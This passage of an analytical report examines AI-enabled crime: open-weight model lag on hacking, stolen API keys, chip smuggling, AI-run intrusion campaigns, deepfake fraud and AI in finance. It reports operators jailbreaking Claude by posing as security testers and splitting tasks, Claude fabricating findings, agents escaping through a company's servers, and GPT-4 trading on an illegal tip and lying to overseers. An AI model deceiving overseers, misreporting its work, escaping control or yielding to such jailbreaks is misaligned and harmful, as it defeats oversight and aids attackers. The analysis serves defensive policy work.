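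Hardware is a partial barrier. The weights of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, take up about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that one common program for running models calls for at least eight high-end Nvidia chips to run Kimi K3, and that a configuration from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 below. A criminal without such hardware can rent it or pay a company that hosts the model, and that company can choose to monitor the criminal.

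### How far behind are open models?

The lag of open models is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open model matching it. Tom's Hardware gives two estimates of the general lag, one by the research institute Epoch AI and one that Mozilla calculated from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on a general index of ability. AISI measured hacking ability, as did Barry for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

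| Source of the estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | General | Best available | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks | Best available | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 4 months |
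| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro (Chinese) | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed, but it does not narrow steadily. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla figures that show closed models leading by 8 percentage points in January 2024 and by almost nothing in February 2025. The lead then grew again to 3.3 points.

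An average lag can also hide an ability that open models lack. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its lag estimates could not predict whether open models would repeat them. Three months later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, running its own code on the target, in 41 attempts, while the best closed models did so in about 20 of 41.

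In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That may be enough for a user who can afford to keep trying, and AISI's cost figures suggest that repeated attempts are cheap. A long run of this test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The simulated network had no active defenders, so success against a real company would probably be rarer.

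The lag limits what a rule binding only the leading developers can achieve. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind on hacking, one with similar hacking skills would appear between about February and May 2027, whatever OpenAI decides. If the leaders stopped for a year and an unbound rival kept up its pace, the rival would catch up after four to seven months and lead for the rest of the year.

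This calculation assumes that followers can progress without anyone to follow, which is doubtful. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models. Nobody can distil a model that its developer keeps internal, so withholding a model may slow the followers too. The lag is also measured from public release, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap between the best private model and the best open one is probably longer than the table shows. A rule for the leaders still gives defenders some months to prepare.

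### Accounts under a false purpose

A closed model is still the best choice for someone who needs the most capable AI, and the simplest way to get access is to pay for it. The developer can still intervene, but how much harm this prevents depends on how early it acts. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* reports that Google stopped a Chinese-linked espionage group while the group was still using Google's Gemini model to design an attack framework. Anthropic disrupted a criminal's extortion operation that used its programming agent, Claude Code, only after the criminal had potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month.

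Developers find misuse hard to spot partly because an honest security tester and an attacker may ask for the same thing. Customers can also split their work between companies. Another group in Google's report could query Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex, and Amazon's CJ Moses describes a Russian-speaking criminal who relied on several commercial AI services. A company that sees only a fraction of the work is less likely to recognise its purpose, and a customer banned by one company can still use the others. Companies would reduce both problems by sharing information about the customers they ban.

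A stricter option is for developers to give the most dangerous abilities only to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. Barnett and colleagues rate such "structured access" as technically ready. It works less well if criminals can fake the check. One of the ARTEX campaigns that Amazon uncovered used live deepfakes, convincing AI-made imitations of a person, to try to pass the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges. Checks also don't stop a criminal who uses the account of a customer who has already passed them.

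### Stolen accounts and computing power

Companies usually connect their software to an AI model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password, and the key's owner is billed for all use. Criminals steal these keys, or the login details of a company's cloud account, and then use the models themselves or sell the access. Researchers at the security firm Sysdig named this LLMjacking in 2024. On 2 November 2026, Google published a report on the trade, based partly on break-ins that its subsidiary Mandiant had investigated. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that thieves ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day for some victims, and that in some attacks the bill reached $1 million before they lost access.

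Some groups now specialise in breaking in, while others run resale services, which Google calls LLM Mixers. One of these services sold unlimited access for about $60 a month, when a comparable legal subscription costs $100 to $250. A supplier of stolen keys to this service made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost one victim nearly $1 million. The service would have needed monthly fees from around 16,000 subscribers to cover such a bill, which supports Google's view that it can profit only with stolen keys.

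Discounts elsewhere were even larger. *FT* (2026), LB.ua's Ukrainian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, says Google found access to leading models on sale for up to 97 per cent off. Some sellers promised a free replacement if the developer closed the account.

Computing time is one of the few costs that an unreliable system imposes on a criminal. In the earlier example, it made up part of the $100 cost of a failed attempt. A criminal with a stolen key can afford many more failures because the victim pays for the computing time.

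One campaign used stolen API keys to pay for the AI models that searched for more keys. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, Amazon's decoy servers, which imitate real ones to attract attackers, received requests from ARTEX agents that contained the agents' records of their own activity. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains that the agents looked for poorly protected AI applications, took their keys, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool for running the models. The records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautioned that the agents had not necessarily breached them all. It linked the activity to several groups connected with China, with only moderate confidence.

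According to LB.ua, criminal and state-linked groups have also broken into companies' cloud servers and installed their own models there. They can then run large open models without owning the hardware, and no AI developer can see what the models are doing. A stolen key to a developer's service gives its user less freedom, because the requests still go to the developer, who can refuse them or notice a sudden change in how a customer behaves.

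Owners who notice a theft can quickly cut off the thief by cancelling the key. Mandiant advises companies to watch for changes to their AI services, because in several cases the intruders had switched on services that the victim was not using. Cancellations seem to hurt the resellers. The $60 service announced several outages, which Google attributes to victims cancelling their keys.

Prices also suggest that supply is not keeping up with demand. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) reports that the average price of AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026. Rising demand alone could explain this, even if security has not improved. Google also found one server holding more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys, including keys for AI services. Still, Google considers the cost of premium models and computing power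 one of the main barriers for attackers, so making stolen access scarcer or less dependable should stop some of them.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gets its full ability without the developer's monitoring. The result is much like an open release, except that the thief may keep the copy private. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that Google has seen attackers targeting companies' proprietary AI assets, but that term covers more than weights, and there is little public evidence of successful thefts from leading developers. In the best-known leak, in 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights online about a week later, and Meta could not get them back.

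Model weights are large files, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that store them. A file as large as Kimi K3 takes about 35 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second. At 1 megabit per second it takes 144 days, and by then an open model might have matched the stolen one. A speed limit does not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so developers also need to restrict who can reach the weights and record each access.

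Barnett and colleagues grade weight security as "Medium", meaning that it needs significant effort before it works in practice. The Hugging Face incident did not involve stolen weights, but it raises concerns about weight security because OpenAI's agents got out through flaws in one of the company's own internal servers, and a skilled intruder might find similar flaws to get in.

### Chips, smuggling and training one's own model

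An actor who trains its own model doesn't depend on anyone else's weights or accounts, but needs thousands of advanced chips to train one near the frontier. Few companies can make these chips, which makes the supply easier for governments to control. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has revised the requirement several times. Smugglers typically get around the rules by selling through companies in other countries and falsely describing the goods or the final buyer.

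The scale of smuggling is uncertain. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, or 4 per cent of the central estimate for 2024. On the same day President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

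In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They put the sales involved at about $2.5 billion. If the allegations are true, the scheme was many times larger than the previous year's network and ran inside the legal supply chain. Prosecutions on this scale should frighten established firms, but they also suggest that many servers can get through before anyone is charged.

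The effect of chip controls on Chinese AI is hard to isolate. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open model is only about three months behind the best closed models, so the controls have not opened a gap of years, but the gap might be even smaller without them. Comparing Chinese models with American open models doesn't help much to measure this effect, because the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Chip controls affect criminals only indirectly, because once a developer has trained a model and published its weights, criminals can use it without buying advanced chips.

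Some proposals would build the controls into the chips. The simplest is a chip that reports its location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a digital signature that no other chip can produce. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip that takes t milliseconds puts the chip at a distance of at most

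d = 300 × t / 2 kilometres

If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometres from that server. A slower answer is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because a congested network can also cause delay. A government would therefore need trusted servers near every approved data centre, and would have to treat a chip that stops answering as possibly smuggled. Someone who extracts the secret key from the chip could fake its location.

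Hardware-enabled guarantees are secure features, in the chip or attached to it, that can prove how someone is using the chip or prevent a forbidden use, such as a training run above a certain size. A chip could also require a licence renewal every few months to keep working.

Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of hardware-based location tracking and rule enforcement as "Low", but rate tracking shipments through manufacturers and inspecting data centres as "High". The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of the most advanced AI, so they have no obvious reason to understate what chips could do. Even a perfect design would apply only to chips with the feature, and chips already in use could keep working for years. Barnett and colleagues therefore want governments to start tracking hardware soon.

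Congress has considered a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 and would require exported AI chips to have some way of verifying their location. Nvidia objected that year to building remote off-switches into chips, arguing that hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. Nvidia has sales to protect, but the objection is reasonable, since an attacker who controlled such a switch could disable computers in hospitals or banks. Location reporting alone carries less of this risk because it does not let anyone turn a chip off.

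### Should developers withhold the most capable weights?

The main argument for restricting open release is that it cannot be undone, whereas a developer who withholds weights can still publish them later. Barnett and colleagues add that most plans for halting dangerous AI need limits on open release, because control may become impossible once powerful models have spread. They accept that such measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that waiting would make even more intrusive measures necessary.

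Restricting open models also harms legitimate users. AISI notes that open models let users keep their data private, adapt the model to their own task, and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including AISI's own, needs access to the weights. Defenders may also need open models in an emergency, as Hugging Face did when closed models refused to help it analyse the July attack. Ordinary companies would lose out too. Business Standard reports Mozilla's finding that 57 per cent of large enterprises have adopted open models, and that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4 has fallen from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. Mozilla attributes much of this fall to open models, but it campaigns for them, so that claim deserves some caution.

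Another objection is that if only a few companies and governments hold the best models, everyone else depends on their judgment and goodwill. Hendrycks and colleagues' warning about states that confine AI to a trusted few applies here. But the restriction need not be so broad. Most of the benefits that AISI lists come from having good models to download, and it is less clear how many require the best model in a dangerous field such as hacking. Developers could also let vetted researchers and defenders work with withheld weights on secure computers, although somebody would still have to decide who qualifies.

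Controls only delay the spread of a model, but a delay of several months can still be worth having, mainly if companies use it to repair their software. The benefit also depends on which developers withhold their models. If only American developers stopped releasing weights, Raschka's comparison suggests that criminals would lose little, because the best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one.

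This leaves a narrower argument for restricting only models that would add a dangerous ability to what anyone can already download. A developer whose model matches an existing open one can fairly say that its release changes little. But if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases could add up to a large increase in danger without any single one looking reckless. A fixed limit on what a released model can do would avoid this, for instance a ban on publishing any model that reliably completes AISI's 32-step attack. Such a ban would probably still allow Kimi K3, which succeeded in one attempt out of ten, but would rule out a successor that succeeded in seven. It would work only if the developer's own government were willing to impose it.

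## What have criminals done with unreliable AI?

Criminals first used language models to write text and fix code, much as office workers do. In June 2024 Cynthia Kaiser of the FBI's cyber division said AI could take a beginner hacker to an intermediate level, according to FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from 'unsophisticated threat actors'* (2024). Google's *AI risk and resilience* describes similar use by state-backed groups, observed in early 2025. These groups asked models for help with code and software flaws, but mostly failed to get around the safeguards or gain new abilities. People still carried out the attacks, so they could discard bad advice.

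Attackers then began using models during the attacks themselves. In November 2025 Google reported the first malware that calls a language model while it runs, for example to write new malicious scripts or disguise its own code, though Google considered the technique immature. In the extortion operation that Anthropic disrupted that summer, Claude Code worked inside victims' networks, but people still directed it closely.

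### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors. The group connected Claude Code to common security-testing tools and targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group divided the work between people and AI.

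A person chose each target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested an exploit, then waited for a person to approve the attack. Once inside, it collected login credentials and worked out which systems they opened, but a person had to approve using them on the most sensitive systems. Claude also sorted stolen data by its value to spies, and a person decided what to keep. It recorded its progress throughout so that another operator could take over.

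Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude worked on a task for one to four hours and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on it. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. People account for only 3 to 5 per cent of the time in these examples, so much of the remaining human effort probably went into preparation.

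The operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. They had more trouble with its reliability, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For instance, it reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but they lost only the time it took to check the false ones.

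Anthropic could see only the use of its own model, and it published no technical traces that outsiders could use to check its account.

### What Google saw in September and November 2026

Google's report of September 2026 describes the theft of credentials in under six hours mentioned in the first section. A person supplied the prompt and the agents' instructions. According to Help Net Security, the agents then searched for vulnerable systems, fixed problems as they arose and changed network addresses without further help. They worked from a victim's cloud servers, which made their traffic look legitimate. Even so, Google said it had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets.

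Two months later, Google reported that attackers had automated both finding and exploiting flaws. Its evidence was exploit_agent, the framework on the exposed server, which ran unattended from comparing a program's versions to launching an exploit.

The server also held scripts for exploring a network after a break-in, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are hidden programs that let an intruder control a web server. One script removed the webshells of rival attackers. Google found these scripts alongside the stolen data, but that does not show that AI agents ran the later stages unattended. The victims' data suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and a person may well have chosen those targets. A comment in a configuration file called the system a "pilot".

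*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion, but Google's words, which the article also quotes, cover only discovery and exploitation.

The November finding may not contradict Google's September statement, which SecurityBrief Asia describes as being only about zero-day attacks. NDTV points out that exploit_agent works on flaws that a vendor has already fixed, so it threatens only systems whose owners have not installed the update. Automating attacks on known flaws is still serious, because many organisations take days or weeks to install an update.

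### ARTEX

GTG-1002 built its own framework, but later attackers could download one. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published the framework ARTEX in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. They automated several phases of intrusions, "from reconnaissance through data exfiltration", according to an FBI alert of 13 November quoted by The Vanguard USA. The operator gives an instruction, and ARTEX's agents turn it into tasks and carry them out. In some intrusions, attackers went from first targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours.

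According to the FBI, ARTEX lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* adds that it is particularly good at finding systems that get less attention from security staff than a company's main products, such as supplier portals and old services. Anthropic has also found that technical skill matters less than it did. It studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users now differ from the rest in how they coordinate AI systems.

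The developer denied any part in the attacks and said ARTEX was meant only for authorised testing. Copies kept spreading after the developer withdrew the code, including a version called ScopeWeaver. It is hard to say how many criminals use them. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that the 1,600 control panels visible online may not all have been used for crime, although the FBI thinks private installations would make the total number of deployments higher.

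Some accounts of ARTEX also report attempted break-ins as successful ones. In October, attackers used ARTEX after compromising ConnectWise, a company whose products include cloud backup. The Vanguard USA reports that this gave them access to more than 2,250 customer environments. But Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) quotes the FBI as describing "attempted authentication", meaning that the attackers tried to log in. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 environments that the attackers had compromised, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

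Reports on Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, differ in a similar way. The Vanguard USA says the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days, while iAfrica says it attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. Both cite the security firm CrowdStrike. The figures may cover different periods or use different definitions of a breach.

The confirmed damage is still considerable. A Chinese-speaking attacker who combined ARTEX with Claude Code exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people at three South Korean banks. South Korean police also arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The group stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

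### Cheap attempts and frequent failures

The best figures on cost come from attackers who used Cairn, an open-source platform that lets AI agents work on a problem together. In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security firm NorForge, found about two dozen Cairn installations that criminals had left visible on the internet, and watched them work. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, Reuters) describes the most active attacker, a Chinese speaker who had started attacking online shops on 25 September. In about three weeks, the hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100.

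The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful break-in took about 23 hours, much of it trial and error. In one case the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and eventually got in through one. A hundred break-ins would take about 96 days if done one at a time, but the agents could work on many sites at once. Fagerland had assumed that agents like these would need some supervision.

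Fagerland estimated the model fees at about $5,000, or $50 for each successful break-in. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* stresses that this is an estimate, not a confirmed bill. According to a Russian-language report, *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), NorForge put the average cost per task at about $5, including failed and abandoned tasks. It put the average success rate across the groups it studied at about 10 per cent.

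These figures are close to the earlier example of a criminal whose agent succeeds once in ten attempts, except that the Cairn hacker paid only about $4 per site, while the example assumed a loss of $100 per failure. The campaign covered its fees if the average break-in was worth more than $50. If the agents had entered only ten sites, a tenth as many, each break-in would have cost $500, which a criminal could still recover if one of the sites handled many card payments.

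Other campaigns also failed at most of their targets:

| Campaign | Targets attacked | Known break-ins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 | A handful | Anthropic |
| Online shops, using Cairn | Over 1,200 | Over 100 | Satter |
| ConnectWise customers, using ARTEX | Over 2,250 | At least 162 | iAfrica |
| Vapor Panda, using ARTEX | Over 200 | At least 9 | iAfrica |

The last two rows imply success rates of about 7 and 4 per cent, but there may be break-ins that nobody has found. The number for the online shops could be too high, because it rests largely on the agents' own records. Deere, a maker of farm equipment, SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents, but most of the listed victims did not reply to Reuters. Claude's false reports in the GTG-1002 campaign show why agents' records need checking, and Amazon had the same problem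 with the records of the ARTEX agents that reached its decoy servers.

Breaking in also doesn't guarantee a profit. Reuters could not establish how much data the Cairn hacker took, if any. Deere saw no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said that the affected site held only product support information. The hacker seems to have wanted lasting access to shops and their payment systems, perhaps for later use. Other criminals did steal data they could sell. One criminal Fagerland watched took a large amount of credit card data, and in September the security firm Gambit documented a series of agent-driven attacks that breached 25 companies and took at least 600,000 card records.

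Criminals can retry after an error only while the opportunity lasts. The criminals who built a zero-day exploit with AI probably spoiled it through their errors, and they lost their chance to try again when the vendor fixed the flaw. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that the company's discovery of the plan may have prevented the attack. Either way, an error that would barely matter to someone trying known flaws on thousands of sites can ruin a plan that depends on secrecy.

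Other people bear most of the burden of failed attempts. A company has to investigate an intrusion even if the intruder found nothing worth taking, much as security staff had to check the PHP exploits that did not work.

### When noisy agents harm the offender

Google says the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", according to Help Net Security. The frameworks leave traffic and traces in code that make them easier to detect. GTG-1002's agents sent thousands of requests, at times several per second, and this sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to discover the group.

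Criminals who automate their attacks can also expose themselves through carelessness. Google learned about exploit_agent because somebody had left a server open, and Fagerland could watch the Cairn attacks for the same reason. The Cairn panels held passwords, API keys and other secrets, and a scanning program confirmed that 11 per cent of those it found were valid. Anyone else who came across the panels, including a rival criminal, could have copied these secrets. When an agent keeps detailed notes, as Claude did for GTG-1002, the notes help the operator but are also evidence for any investigator who obtains them.

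Making more attempts also gives investigators more chances. Suppose that each attack has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing who is behind it, and that being identified costs the offender the equivalent of $1 million. Over 1,200 independent attacks, the chance of being identified is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,200 ≈ 0.70

The expected loss is about $700,000, or $7,000 for each of 100 successful break-ins, which is 140 times the model fees. The numbers are invented, but in this example an attack that looks almost free may be expensive if the police can reach the offender. An operator who expects never to be identified can ignore this cost.

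So far, investigators have identified many more operations than people running them. Fagerland watched one hacker for weeks, but the published accounts identify that person only as a Chinese speaker. Alerts also don't always give defenders enough time to react. According to Infosecurity Magazine, ARTEX can reach its goal before staff have coordinated a response to any alerts it sets off. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier as they and their models improve, so the traces they leave may be a temporary weakness.

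An operator could reduce the noise and mistakes by approving each step, but this would use up much of the time the agents save. In a case called BOSSAI, researchers at the security firm Acronis found one person running more than 10 AI models against targets that included emergency services and government systems in Taiwan. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* reports that the operator had set several tools to run without approval. A mistake by such an agent could disrupt an emergency service before the operator noticed, even if the operator only wanted to steal information.

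### Fraud with imitated voices and faces

Deepfakes don't have to work every time either. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a request, apparently from the chief financial officer, for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what turned out to be deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) and learned of the fraud only after contacting head office.

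Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prepared the videos in advance from public recordings. The imitations gave orders but hardly interacted with the employee, and the call ended abruptly. A real conversation would probably have exposed them, but the fraudsters controlled the meeting and could keep it short.

A fraudster whose call fails may lose almost nothing and can try another company. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that a Ferrari executive became suspicious of a caller who sounded like the company's chief executive. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung up.

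The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 22,000 complaints in 2025 that involved AI, with losses of about $893 million, mostly from investment fraud. Total reported losses were nearly $21 billion, so the AI-related share was about 4 per cent. Many victims never complain, and some who do may not realise that the fraudster used AI, so the true amount could be much higher. But some of these frauds would have succeeded without AI.

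Fraud and hacking increasingly overlap. A suspected North Korean group posed as recruiters to approach people at cryptocurrency companies, then sent them to fake meeting sites that led them to install malware. Google could confirm that AI had produced the recruiters' photos because they carried SynthID, its invisible watermark for AI-generated images. A watermark helps victims only if the attackers' tool adds one and somebody checks for it in time.

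### Mass-casualty crime

Making up for an AI's errors by trying many times is harder with biological or chemical weapons. Each attempt needs materials, equipment and skilled work, and a mistake can injure the person who makes it. A language model can give instructions, but somebody still has to carry them out in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help makes a difference in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into a group that could use language models and a group that had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, they attempted laboratory tasks that together represent part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people in the language-model group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per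 cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was significant either. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have helped somewhat, but not enough for more novices to finish the sequence.

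So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 9 percentage points lower with language models to 6 points higher. At the upper end, the models would have nearly doubled the completion rate. Completing the sequence is also not enough to make a weapon, which would require further steps that the trial did not include.

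The result is even weaker evidence about later models. In early 2025 Google found that attackers had mostly failed to gain new abilities from AI, but by late 2026 it had found them automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. AI's usefulness to novices in biology may grow more slowly, because a better model does not give them manual skill in the lab. It might still diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph or help the user ask better questions. Measuring how much this helps would require a new trial, and none with 2026 models seems to have been published.

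The trial also studied novices, whereas Aum Shinrikyo, the best-known group to pursue such weapons, had trained scientists. The Japanese religious cult tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig et al., 2011), a Center for a New American Security study that drew on interviews with imprisoned former members, describes a long series of failures. The cult's biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. In one, it released a practically harmless strain of anthrax of the kind used in animal vaccines.

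Aum then put more effort into chemical weapons and continued despite repeated accidents. A senior member nearly died of nerve-agent poisoning during an attempt to kill a rival religious leader. Leaks from its factory led neighbours to complain, and investigators later found chemical traces in the soil nearby. In June 1994 the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands.

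Unreliable technology did limit the damage. Aum destroyed most of its stock after a newspaper reported the traces in the soil. The sarin for the subway attack was an impure batch that members made in a hurry because they expected a police raid. But the cult carried on despite the failures and the injuries to its own members. A company would normally stop a project that poisoned its staff and attracted the police, but Aum's leaders believed a catastrophic war was coming and put the weapons ahead of their followers' safety. A group like this would be unlikely to reject an AI model because some of its advice was wrong or dangerous.

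## Do traders and financial firms deploy AI that may fail?

Most financial firms have reputations, licences and money to lose, which should make them more careful than a criminal with stolen keys. But they also have reasons to hurry, because waiting for a person to approve each trade can mean losing it to a faster competitor. People in finance also often take a larger share of gains than of losses.

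Suppose a fund has $10 million of its owners' money and $90 million of loans. It runs an AI trading system with a 90 per cent chance of making $5 million and a 10 per cent chance of losing $50 million. On average, the system loses $0.5 million. But because of limited liability, the owners can lose only their $10 million, so they gain $3.5 million on average. The lenders lose $40 million when the system fails, or $4 million on average. A trader who gets a bonus of 10 per cent of any profit and repays nothing after a loss would receive $450,000 on average.

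Lenders who understood the system would demand about $4.4 million more in interest whenever it succeeded. The owners would then bear the whole average loss and have no reason to run it. Lenders who expect a government rescue have less reason to demand the extra interest. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) point out in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that government guarantees are fundamental to financial regulation, and that firms that know this may act in ways that make rescues more likely.

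Some of the fastest traders borrow heavily. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England found that hedge funds' leverage (their use of borrowed money) was still high by historical standards, and that many funds were pursuing similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets.

### Employees who stay just inside the law

Danielsson and Uthemann expect most harmful use of AI in finance to come from employees of financial institutions who are careful not to break the law. These firms have plenty of money and skilled staff, and usually care little about the wider effects of what they do. Rules cannot cover every situation, and supervisors can watch only a small part of the system. Someone trying to exploit this needs to find only one gap, and AI is good at finding gaps. An employee who finds one can profit at the expense of clients, other traders or the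 employer, whose internal controls may have gaps too. In an extreme case, an employee could deliberately cause stress in a market to profit from knowing about it in advance.

This forecast is not based on a count of cases, but the incentives make it plausible. Traders can go to prison for breaking the law, but if they use a loophole they risk at most losing their jobs, and perhaps not even that if the firm shares the profit.

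An AI system may break the law without an employee asking it to. In an experiment that Danielsson and Uthemann describe, researchers told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal stock tip. The model traded on the tip and lied about it to its overseers. GPT-4 is now several generations old and the trading was simulated, but a similar system could do the same for an employee who asked only for profit and never looked closely at how the system made it.

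### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, nearly went bankrupt in 2012 because of a fault in software that used no machine learning. In late July its engineers installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges, but missed one of the eight. The new code reused an old setting, which on the eighth server switched on a function Knight had abandoned years before. According to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, the system could then no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

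In the 45 minutes after the market opened on 1 August, the system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. According to the regulator's order, which Courthouse News quotes, Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. Getting out of these positions cost Knight more than $460 million.

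Knight had a chance to prevent this. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers faulty too.

Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss. A group of other financial firms invested $400 million for a stake of roughly 70 per cent, and the company merged with a competitor the next year. Knight also paid a $12 million fine, less than 3 per cent of the trading loss. Taxpayers paid nothing, and the traders on the other side of Knight's orders gained. Knight's case is almost the opposite of the fund that leaves its losses to lenders, because Knight bore the losses from its own failure. It still didn't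 prevent the failure, because its managers didn't know they were taking the risk.

### Spoofing and the 2010 flash crash

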